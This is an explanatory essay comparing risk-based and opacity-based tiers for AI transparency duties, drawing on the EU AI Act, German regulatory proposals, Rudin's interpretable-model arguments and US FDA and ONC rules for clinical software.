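# Should AI transparency duties depend on a system's risk or on its opacity?

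## What a transparency rule demands, and what risk and opacity mean

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to document an AI system, or to disclose or explain it to a regulator, a customer, an affected person or the public. Governments have written such duties into laws on hiring, credit and medical devices. The broadest set is in the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Most of these laws sort systems into tiers, each with its own duties, and put the heaviest duties on the systems that could do the most harm. Some rules and proposals sort systems by how hard they are to understand, and a few use both criteria.

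The sorting matters because documentation costs money. In late 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, estimated for the Commission what compliance would cost. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bases its estimates on a system that costs EUR 170,000 to develop. Writing the technical file would take 150 hours, a figure taken from the paperwork for laptops, and would cost EUR 4,800 at EUR 32 an hour. If an outside body had to review the file, audit the records and test the system, its fees would bring the total to EUR 23,000, or 13.5% of the development cost. The EUR 4,800 estimate is probably too low. Most of the experts at the team's own workshop thought AI specialists would cost more than EUR 32 an hour, and a medical device expert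 put the file for a small firm's product at EUR 10,000 to 30,000, though that included internal testing.

Paperwork is also only part of the cost, since a company has to check its training data and arrange human oversight before it can document either. DataGuidance reported the study's estimate for all of this as about EUR 30,000 a year for an average product, or roughly 17% of the investment. Critics then applied the 17% to all European spending on AI. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the figure holds only for high-risk systems, and only for firms that do none of the work already. A firm without a quality management system must also build one, which costs EUR 193,000 to 330,000, plus EUR 71,400 a year to maintain.

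The team projected EU-wide compliance costs of EUR 3.5 to 7.3 billion in 2025 if the duties covered every AI system. The projection for high-risk systems alone was a tenth of that, because the team assumed that one system in ten was high-risk. They conceded that nobody knew the real share, which would depend on the legal definition and on how companies reacted to it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relief for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation, with estimated savings of at least EUR 225 million a year, as Eunews (2025) reported. A July 2026 amendment to the Act now lets those companies use a simplified form.

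### What a duty can demand, and who reads it

"Transparency" has no settled meaning in this field. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) compares seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the AI Act, and finds that they differ considerably on what information to provide and to whom. It lists as possible readers users, affected people who do not use the system themselves, operators, auditors, regulators and developers. A drafter has to choose among them, because a document that serves one may be useless to another.

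The AI Act contains most of the available options. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A software company that sells a triage tool is a provider, and the hospital that uses it is a deployer.

The technical file is the provider's main document. Article 11 of the amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write the file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The file must allow public authorities and notified bodies, the certifiers that check products under EU law, to judge whether the system complies. The provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years.

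Deployers get instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. If the system has technical features that help explain its outputs, the instructions must describe them. Article 13 also requires the provider to build the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

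The public and the people a system affects get much shorter documents. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data protection and AI law, describes a public database in which high-risk systems must appear. It also describes notices that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at certain kinds of AI-generated content. Under *Article 86*, the official text of that provision published by the European Commission, a person who faces a decision based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects, can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. On the training chapter's reading, the deployer need not explain the logic behind the decision. For automated decisions, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful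 information about that logic.

Inspectors have the most access. In certain cases, the authorities that enforce the AI Act can obtain a high-risk system's documentation, data sets and even source code. They must keep this material confidential, so trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to their access than to publication.

These duties require very different amounts of work. A notice may be one line of text on a screen, while a technical file takes weeks to prepare and individual explanations take work each time a person asks. Some duties are also harder to meet when nobody fully understands the system. A provider can write a complete technical file for a neural network, since the file can record how engineers built, trained and tested it. Telling one patient why the network ranked another patient higher is harder, and a faithful explanation may not be possible. A drafter who decides that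 a system needs more transparency still has to choose which of these duties to impose.

Companies do not yet have to produce the technical file or the instructions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendment, legislators postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

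### Risk

Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, judged for a particular use of the system. The AI Act's definition is nearly the same. The usual shorthand is a product:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose a room-booking program double-books a room one time in 20, wasting five minutes each time, while a hospital program sends one urgent patient in 2,000 to the back of the queue. The booking program fails a hundred times as often, but the hospital program carries far more risk because a patient who waits too long may die.

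Regulators can rarely calculate this with real numbers. Failure rates are uncertain before a system is in use, and there is no common unit for measuring a lost benefit, a wrongful refusal of credit and a physical injury. Legislators therefore use signs of severity instead. When the Commission considers adding a use to the Act's high-risk list, its criteria include how many people the harm could reach, whether they can realistically opt out and whether the outcome can be reversed.

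Because risk is assessed "for a particular use", similar systems can be classified differently. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, a system that scores customers' creditworthiness for a loan is on the high-risk list, while one that sorts a bank's customers for marketing offers is not. The two might use much the same data and the same kind of model. The law distinguishes them by intended purpose, the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a new purpose can change a system's risk without any change to its code.

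### Opacity

Opacity is how hard it is for a given audience to understand why a system produces its outputs. In the standard account, the 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company or public agency knows how its system works but does not disclose it, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. A university that published how its cheating detector works, for example, would help students evade it. Another source is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when they are public. The last is the complexity of the model. A neural network computes its output from many learned values, often millions or more, which do not correspond to reasons a person would recognise. Even an expert with all the code and values may be unable to say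 why a given case came out as it did.

Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and a plain-language account or a competent adviser addresses lack of expertise, but these do little about complexity. To address complexity, a provider can switch to an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. The provider can instead add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. This account may not match the model's calculation.

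A system's opacity therefore depends on who is looking at it. If a benefits agency keeps its scoring formula confidential, claimants cannot see it, but an inspector with a right of access can read it in an afternoon. If the agency publishes the formula as source code, a programmer at an advice charity can follow it, but most claimants still cannot. Publishing a neural network helps that programmer much less, and even the developer's own engineers understand it only partly. A law that ties duties to opacity therefore has to name an audience. It also needs a way to measure how well that audience understands the system, which is difficult.

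### Four example systems

Four systems show how risk and opacity can differ. The first is a spreadsheet that assigns meeting rooms by a few visible rules. The second is a music recommender that runs on a neural network. Its engineers cannot trace why it offered a particular song, but a listener who dislikes the song can skip it. The third is a published formula for welfare eligibility that gives claimants points for low income, dependants or disability and accepts those who score above a set total. Anyone can redo the addition by hand, but a claimant who falls short may be unable to pay the rent. The fourth is a neural network that ranks patients in a hospital emergency department by urgency.

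| System | Risk | Opacity | Duty if risk decides | Duty if opacity decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room spreadsheet | Low | Low | Light | Light |
| Music recommender | Low | High | Light | Heavy |
| Welfare points formula | High | Low | Heavy | Light |
| Hospital triage tool | High | High | Heavy | Heavy |

Whether duties depend on risk or opacity, the spreadsheet falls in the light tier and the triage tool in the heavy one. The two measures differ only on the recommender and the welfare formula, so the choice between them matters only for systems like those two. The risk and opacity labels are simplifications. A musician whose income depends on the recommender might not consider its stakes low, and the welfare formula is clear only while the agency publishes it in a form claimants can use.

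The comparison in the table assumes a law that covers all four systems. The AI Act would not, because a system must count as an "AI system" before anyone considers its risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, exclude ordinary spreadsheets without AI features and software that only carries out fixed rules written by people. This rules out the room scheduler and very probably the welfare formula, even though the Commission's own examples of high-risk uses include AI systems that decide eligibility for unemployment benefit. The definition resembles an opacity test but is not a consistent one, because it includes older medical expert systems, which reason from rules that doctors supplied, even though a careful reader could follow many of them. It also includes the triage tool, and the Commission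 counts the ranking of emergency patients as high-risk. The recommender is an AI system too, but most AI systems carry no duties under the Act.

The main reason to base transparency duties on risk is that documentation is worth its cost where it can prevent serious harm. A full technical file for the music recommender would cost about as much as one for the triage tool, but would at most prevent some poor song recommendations.

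The main reason to base transparency duties on opacity is that people need documentation most when they cannot find out for themselves how a system works. A claimant can check a published formula without any documentation, but an error inside a neural network can go unnoticed for years. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, makes the related point that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know why a company or agency made it.

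## Setting the duty by the stakes of the decision

Under a risk-tiered rule, a company identifies its system's intended use, looks up the tier the law assigns to that use, and carries out that tier's duties. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications owes the EU AI Act's full set of high-risk duties, because the software is intended for recruitment and the Act lists recruitment as high-risk. Nobody has to find out whether the software counts keywords or runs a neural network. If the same firm sells a recipe recommender with a far more complicated model, it owes no technical file for that product.

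### From the German pyramid to the risk matrix

Before the AI Act, the Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert panel of the German federal government, proposed a closely similar set of tiers. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm, drawn as a pyramid with a ban at the top. The panel judged potential for harm by severity and likelihood. Severity covered the rights at stake and the number of people affected. Likelihood depended partly on how large a part the system plays in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects.

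Transparency duties rise with the level. At Level 1 an operator has no duties beyond the quality rules for ordinary products. From Level 2 it must tell people that it uses an algorithmic system and publish a risk assessment covering the data, the model's logic and its error rates. At Level 3 it may also need a licence. At Level 4 the panel was prepared to require publication of the factors in the calculation, their weights, the data and the model itself, along with a live connection that would let supervisors watch the system run. Regardless of level, the operator must label a machine if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically troubling way. The panel wanted an EU regulation along these lines, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

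Krafft and Zweig (2019) had earlier used two scales where the panel used one. Their report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, placed systems on a matrix. One axis is the damage that wrong judgements could do to individuals and to society. The other is how easily a person can get a second assessment. A shopper who dislikes one shop's recommendations can go to another shop. A taxpayer cannot choose another tax office, but can object to an automated assessment and have an official redo it. People with neither option depend entirely on the system's decision, so the risk is higher.

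In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König later broadened the second axis into "scope for agency loss", the room a system has to act against the legitimate interests of the people it judges. The axis still includes dependence, along with whether people can judge the output for themselves, whether a human reviews it, and whether the system is complex enough to behave in ways nobody foresaw. Because complexity is also a source of opacity, the later matrix does not purely measure stakes.

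Both versions have five classes, and in the 2019 version each class keeps the duties of the classes below it.

| Class | Example | Transparency duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picking clothes to suit a customer's taste | None, unless someone suspects harm |
| 1 | Placing advertisements in search results | Describe the system in general terms, state how well it performs and by what measure, and let outsiders test it |
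| 2 | Selecting job applicants | Also describe the input data and let others verify the system's goals and quality |
| 3 | Detecting breast cancer in scans | Also let experts trace how the system reaches its decisions, possibly by using only interpretable models |
| 4 | Lethal autonomous weapons (a disputed case) | No use allowed |

Krafft and Zweig illustrated the 2019 classes using only recommender systems, to show that one technique can appear anywhere on the matrix. They put Google's search engine in Class 1, partly because a 2017 study of search results from more than 4,000 volunteers had found almost no personalisation. If Google began to tailor results heavily, the search engine's class could rise even if people still used it for the same purpose.

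### The tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act has four tiers. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices in the top tier, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems come next and are subject to nearly all the documentation duties. The third tier covers systems that require only a notice, such as chatbots and image generators. The remaining systems have no duties specific to their tier. A separate chapter sets duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses.

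A system can become high-risk by two routes, the first of which is through product safety law. Under Article 6 of the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduce, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside body's approval before sale. AI that helps steer a surgical robot is a typical case. The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude components that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

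The second route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. It covers particular uses, such as scoring exams or filtering job applications, in areas that include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A listed system can still be exempt from the tier under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions.

### What a high-risk system owes

Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain. The provider describes the system's purpose and versions, its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. The file also records where the training data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned them. It includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, the arrangements for human oversight, the risk management system and a plan for monitoring the product after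 sale.

Article 12 also requires the system to log events automatically while it runs. The logs must enable the provider and deployer to spot dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

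The instructions for use under Article 13 give the deployer a shorter account. They must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known dangers, how to collect and read its logs and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. A hospital could learn from them, for instance, that a triage tool is less accurate for children. Providers of most systems on the Annex III list must also register themselves and the system in the public EU database before selling it.

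These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the duties they cover. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A provider who starts a technical file now must therefore work largely from the Act's general wording.

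### Opacity as the reason, risk as the trigger

Legislators justified these duties as much by opacity as by harm. Recital 72, in the Act's preamble, presents transparency towards deployers as an answer to concerns about the opacity and complexity of certain AI systems. The European Commission similarly argues in its overview that because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, it can be hard to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

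Yet opacity plays no part in deciding which systems the duties cover. Neither route in Article 6 mentions it, and it is not among the eleven criteria in Article 7 for adding uses to Annex III. The closest criterion is an imbalance of power or knowledge between the deployer and the people affected.

One sensible reading of this mismatch is that legislators may have regarded opacity as a common problem of AI and used risk to choose where solving it was worth the burden. The Commission's two examples, hiring and benefits, fit this reading because both are high-stakes decisions. On this reading, the design works well as long as most high-risk systems are opaque. The Act's drafters evidently expected exceptions, since Article 10 has a special rule for high-risk systems that involve no training on data. For those systems, the data requirements cover only the test data, and the other duties still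 apply.

Opacity does affect what a provider must do to comply. Article 13 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which could mean more work for a neural network than for a short list of rules. How much more is unclear. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, concludes that regulators still need to settle, sector by sector, when a provider must use an interpretable model or add post-hoc explanations, but expects that information about a system's capabilities and limits will usually be enough. The paper comes from the think tank CERRE and had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, and this view would suit companies that sell complex models. Article 13 also requires that deployers can interpret a system's output, so a regulator could reasonably demand more than information about capabilities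 and limits.

### The case for risk tiers

The basic argument for risk tiers is that they direct spending on documentation to the systems that could do serious harm. Krafft and Zweig warn that monitoring every system to the same depth would tie up staff in agencies and companies for no benefit. A customer who gets bad suggestions from a clothing shop's recommender will notice after a few of them and can shop elsewhere, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis may notice too late.

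Risk tiers also do not depend on the technology. If a firm replaces keyword matching with a language model in recruitment, the decision matters just as much to applicants, so the firm stays in the same tier. Legislators do not have to revise the tiers for each new technique, and regulators do not have to examine a model's internals to classify it. A provider also cannot get into a lighter tier by arguing that its model is easy to understand, a claim that would be hard to check. Providers can still try to understate how important the use is.

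Basing the duty on the stakes also has the advantage of treating affected people equally. An applicant loses the same job whether a crude keyword filter or a neural network wrongly rejects them, and either way they have an interest in knowing that someone tested the software.

This neutrality makes the requirements vague. As Schnurr points out, the same abstract requirements have to fit systems that process tables, images, text and video, in fields with little in common. Providers are therefore unsure what counts as enough. Standards for particular sectors could reduce this uncertainty, but past missed deadlines suggest that they take years to write.

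### Ageing lists

A fixed list can only include uses that its drafters thought of. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states' governments had to add one. The ban on apps that create fake nude images came only with the 2026 amendment, two years after the Act was adopted.

The usual reply is that legislators can build in a way to update the list. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. But the new use must fall within an area the annex already covers, so a dangerous use in an entirely new area has to wait for legislation.

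Another reply is to write criteria instead of a list. The Data Ethics Commission wanted legislators to develop a single assessment scheme for every algorithmic system. Criteria stay useful for longer, since they can apply to uses nobody had imagined when they were written, but they are less predictable. Krafft and Zweig concede that people with different viewpoints will place the same system differently on their matrix, and suggest workshops in which all the main parties agree on a class. Workshops might be practical for a national credit score, but hardly for thousands of commercial products. As a compromise, the AI Act gives companies a list and gives the European Commission criteria for revising it. This seems the better choice for a law that applies to so many parties, provided that the Commission revises the list promptly.

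### Clear systems that pay the full price

A risk-tiered rule gives a provider no credit for building a system that people can understand. Suppose a large manufacturer sells a medical expert system that applies a few dozen rules written by doctors, and the product needs outside approval as a medical device. The manufacturer must provide a technical file, logs, instructions and human oversight, just as it would for a neural network. The Act allows a simplified technical file only for small companies, even if their models are opaque, so this manufacturer must complete the full one.

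The rule therefore does little to encourage simpler models. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) describes a proposal that would change this by rating the system and its application on separate axes. Its example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict, from 137 parameters, whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers showed that a tool with fewer parameters could be less biased and easier to understand. On the proposed matrix, such a change could move the system from the red zone to the yellow. Under the AI Act, a listed system simplified in this way would stay in the high-risk tier.

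Defenders of risk tiers can answer that a system people understand may still be wrong. A welfare claimant can redo the addition in a published points formula, but this does not show whether the agency tested the points against real need or whether its income records are up to date. Many of the high-risk duties concern data, testing and oversight, which matter even when everyone can read the system.

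Defenders of risk-based duties can also argue that clear systems are easier to document, even when the duties are identical. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) support this indirectly in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Together with staff from an Italian bank, they turned the EU AI Act's requirements into a checklist for a recruitment system that uses another company's language model. The system's provider is responsible for the evidence of compliance, but the model's developer holds some of the necessary information and may keep it secret. Even with an openly available model, the provider may be unable to reconstruct how it works. Keyword matching is comparatively transparent, though it is worse at recognising that two differently worded CVs mean the same thing.

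The study did not measure hours or costs, so the size of the saving is unknown. Using a simple model will hardly reduce some costs, such as setting up a quality management system or registering the product. The objection is therefore strongest for large companies with simple systems. Drafters could address much of it by extending the simplified form to interpretable models, but they would need a test for which models qualify.

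### Low-risk systems that nobody examines

A wrong classification can also go unnoticed. If a system starts in the lowest tier, its provider does not have to document it, and without documentation it is harder to discover that the system belonged in a higher tier. Opacity makes the error even harder to discover because outsiders cannot easily work out what the system is doing.

Krafft and Zweig give an example of a risk that looked like no more than an annoyance. Airlines use algorithms to allocate seats, and a survey found that 35% of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their group, against an average of 18%. But according to a later study by the Royal Aeronautical Society, separated family members try to reach each other in an emergency, sometimes against the flow of people towards the exits, and this can seriously delay an evacuation.

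The example shows that first impressions of risk can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence for documenting opaque systems, because the danger came from how families behave in a cabin. Even a complete description of the seating algorithm would not have revealed the danger. The same report's hypothetical case of an advertising system that shows one group of people more expensive goods than another fits the objection better. Each customer sees only their own advertisements, so the pattern could persist for years without anyone noticing.

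For such cases, Krafft and Zweig propose an investigation whenever there are grounds for suspicion. Investigators would compare the average prices that the two groups see and move the system to a higher class if they found a real difference. Article 79 of the AI Act similarly lets authorities evaluate an AI system when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. Both approaches depend on someone becoming suspicious first, and a provider in the lowest tier will not have a technical file ready for investigators.

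A better reply is to require a little openness before anyone suspects harm. In Class 1 of the matrix, the operator must provide an interface that lets outsiders try different inputs and compare the outputs. Outsiders can run these tests without understanding the model, and the tests would detect the price difference in the advertising example. Krafft and colleagues add that uncertainty about how a system will behave can itself justify stricter rules. This answers the objection, but it does so by counting something close to opacity as part of risk.

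Some opaque systems need even less. The proposal that the Weizenbaum Institute describes has an axis for problems such as opacity, but it still puts a dating app with uninterpretable results in the green zone, on the grounds that people join voluntarily and need not fear physical or financial damage. That may be right, but a similar first impression about airline seating turned out to be wrong.

### The four example systems

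The three schemes would treat the four example systems differently. Neither the German panel nor the designers of the matrix rated these systems, so the ratings in the first two columns are inferred from their published criteria.

| System | German pyramid | Risk matrix | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room spreadsheet | Level 1 | Class 0 | Outside the Act |
| Music recommender | Level 1 or 2 | Class 0 or 1 | No documentation duties |
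| Welfare points formula | Level 3 or 4 | Class 2 or 3 | Very probably outside the Act |
| Hospital triage tool | Level 4 | Class 3 | High-risk |

The spreadsheet and the triage tool are straightforward cases. From 2 December 2027, the triage tool's provider will have to keep a technical file and logs, supply instructions and register the tool. If the tool is also a medical device that needs outside approval, it is also high-risk under the product route.

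The recommender's rating depends on whose interests count. A listener who dislikes a song can skip it or change services, which suggests Class 0. But a streaming service could favour songs on which it pays lower royalties. Listeners would lose little and be unable to detect the bias, but some musicians could lose a good part of their income. This case closely resembles the search advertisements in Class 1, so the service would have to permit outside testing but would not have to reveal its model. The AI Act has no such intermediate duty.

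The stakes of the welfare formula are high, and the claimant has no other agency to turn to. A quick appeal to a human official would lower the formula's rating on the matrix, as it does for automated tax assessments. But Krafft and Zweig designed the matrix for systems that learn from data, so it wasn't meant for cases like the formula. The AI Act very probably excludes the formula for a similar reason. If the agency replaced it with a model trained on past decisions, the new system would fall under Annex III and be subject to the full set of duties, although a wrongly refused claimant would lose the same money under either system.

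## Setting the duty by how hard the system is to understand

Under an opacity-tiered rule, a developer has to establish how well a named audience understands its system, and its transparency duties increase as that understanding decreases. The manufacturer of the medical expert system in the previous section would have few duties because doctors can read the system's few dozen rules, while a competitor selling a neural network for the same purpose would have to provide a full technical file. Unlike risk tiers, the rule would therefore give developers a reason to prefer the simpler model. Legislators have so far tried this approach mostly in particular fields, such as clinical software and product liability, and usually alongside some test of how much is at stake.

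### Rudin's two proposals

The best-known proposals come from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A "black box" here is a model that is opaque because it is complex or secret. A weaker proposal would allow black boxes but require anyone who introduces one to report how accurate interpretable methods are, so that customers and regulators could judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity.

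Both proposals use stakes to set their scope, and opacity matters only for decisions within that scope. The ban applies only to certain high-stakes decisions, and the reporting duty is a softer version of it. Rudin warns that too broad a ban could drive companies out of useful work. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's later statement to the US Senate, lists bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions as the minimum coverage. It allows exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check the result.

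Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program from the previous section that predicts reoffending. She compares it with a model that has only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two made errors at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can see that the short model counts being young against a defendant, and also being male if the defendant is 18 to 20, and can object to that. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

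A computer found the three rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute for the Florida data, but such problems can be very hard to compute. They also need analysts who know the field, and many organisations have nobody with the training. A further cost falls on companies that charge for each prediction, since few customers would keep paying for three rules that they can read for themselves. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and publishing the model.

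A developer could comply with either proposal in form only. The ban applies only if somebody finds an equally accurate interpretable model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to look hard. Under the reporting duty, the company could spend months tuning its neural network, run a standard decision tree in an afternoon, and truthfully report a large gap in accuracy. A regulator could specify which interpretable methods qualify for the comparison, or let outsiders try their own on the same data, although medical and credit records are difficult to share. The ban also needs a margin within which two models count as equally accurate, because otherwise it would allow a black box that is better by only a tenth of a percentage point.

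### Do simple models keep up?

How much the ban would cover depends on how often an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box. Rudin's strongest evidence is from credit. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest with Google and several universities to predict who would default on a loan. The organisers did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

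Rudin's team entered an interpretable model anyway. Their two-layer additive model sorts the items in a credit history into small groups, scores each group, and combines the scores. It was right in 73.8% of cases, against about 73% for the best black boxes, and its AUC was 0.806, against their 0.80. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. These results show that the black boxes had no advantage, but the differences are too small to show that the simple model was more accurate.

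Rudin gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. When data are limited and the outcome is uncertain, many models fit almost equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. The argument applies best to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. It is weaker for images, speech and text, where Rudin accepts that very complex models have an advantage.

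Later evidence on tabular data is mixed. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. But black boxes have improved. In *Nature* in January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, which beat earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Most of the strong methods it beat were black boxes too, so the result does not show whether interpretable models now trail, or by how much. It does mean that a regulator cannot treat the 2018 contest as settling the matter for tabular data.

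For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head and throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but they are only partly interpretable, because a viewer can see which patches were matched but not why the network scored them as similar. Nothing comparable exists for the language models now used to read job applications. Rudin's ban would therefore affect credit scoring and bail much more than recruitment software.

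### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law already contains an opacity test for clinical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from medical device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional rather than a patient. Finally, it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software.

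A product that fails any one criterion is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. If the product meets every criterion, the developer instead pays for written disclosures and sometimes for tests of whether doctors can use them, which should usually cost much less than FDA review.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance, sets out what a reviewable product should disclose. The developer should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The guidance includes AI among the possible methods, so a neural network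 can count as reviewable.

In one FDA example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it names the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's record matches them. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced the advice. The developer could fix the first two problems by disclosing more. It could try to fix the last with a post-hoc explanation, but that may mislead the doctor.

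The FDA also considers how much time a doctor has. It treats an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device however well the developer explains it, because it thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. This is a sensible refinement of opacity, since an explanation that would be clear after an hour's study may be useless to a doctor who has only a minute. It also brings in risk, because urgent decisions are often dangerous. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical, although one of the FDA's examples treats predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as too urgent.

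The FDA's guidance has become more lenient. In 2022 the agency treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. Since January 2026 it has tolerated some software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the acceptance of single recommendations a significant departure. The FDA does this by choosing not to enforce the rules, so it could reverse the policy without new legislation.

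A less noticed change is in the explanation that the guidance recommends. The 2022 version recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the advice. The 2026 version recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, and warns against overloading the doctor with information. Shorter explanations may be more useful to a busy doctor, but they also make it easier to comply in form only. A developer could write that it applied machine learning to hospital records, describe the data, and attach a list of influential variables that nobody has checked against the model. The legal test also depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. A label that urges doctors to use their own judgement supports the developer's case even if most of them accept the advice without checking it.

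### Thirty-one facts or thirteen

US rules on health records used a simpler trigger. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the record software that hospitals use. Its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024), distinguished predictive tools, which learn relationships from training data, from tools that apply rules people wrote. A sepsis score trained on past patients is predictive, while an alert that follows a published guideline is rule-based. The rule required that users have access to 31 "source attributes" for a predictive tool and 13 for a rule-based one.

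The shorter list covered the developer, the funding, the published source of the rule, its dates, and whether it used details such as race or age. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that from January 2025, developers of predictive tools had to provide facts including the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. They also had to apply risk management to these tools.

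This trigger is easy to apply because a developer knows whether it trained a model, but it is a crude measure of opacity. A developer had to provide 31 facts about a five-factor formula learned from data, even if a nurse could calculate it on paper. For a system of a thousand hand-written alerts, the developer had to provide 13 facts about each alert, however hard it was to predict how the alerts would interact.

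A developer could also meet the duty in form without much difficulty, by filling in the fields with generalities or, for some fields such as validation on outside data, stating that the information was unavailable. Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised the rule that only a limited set of identified users had to be given access. The rule did not ensure that the doctor who saw the score had read the facts behind it.

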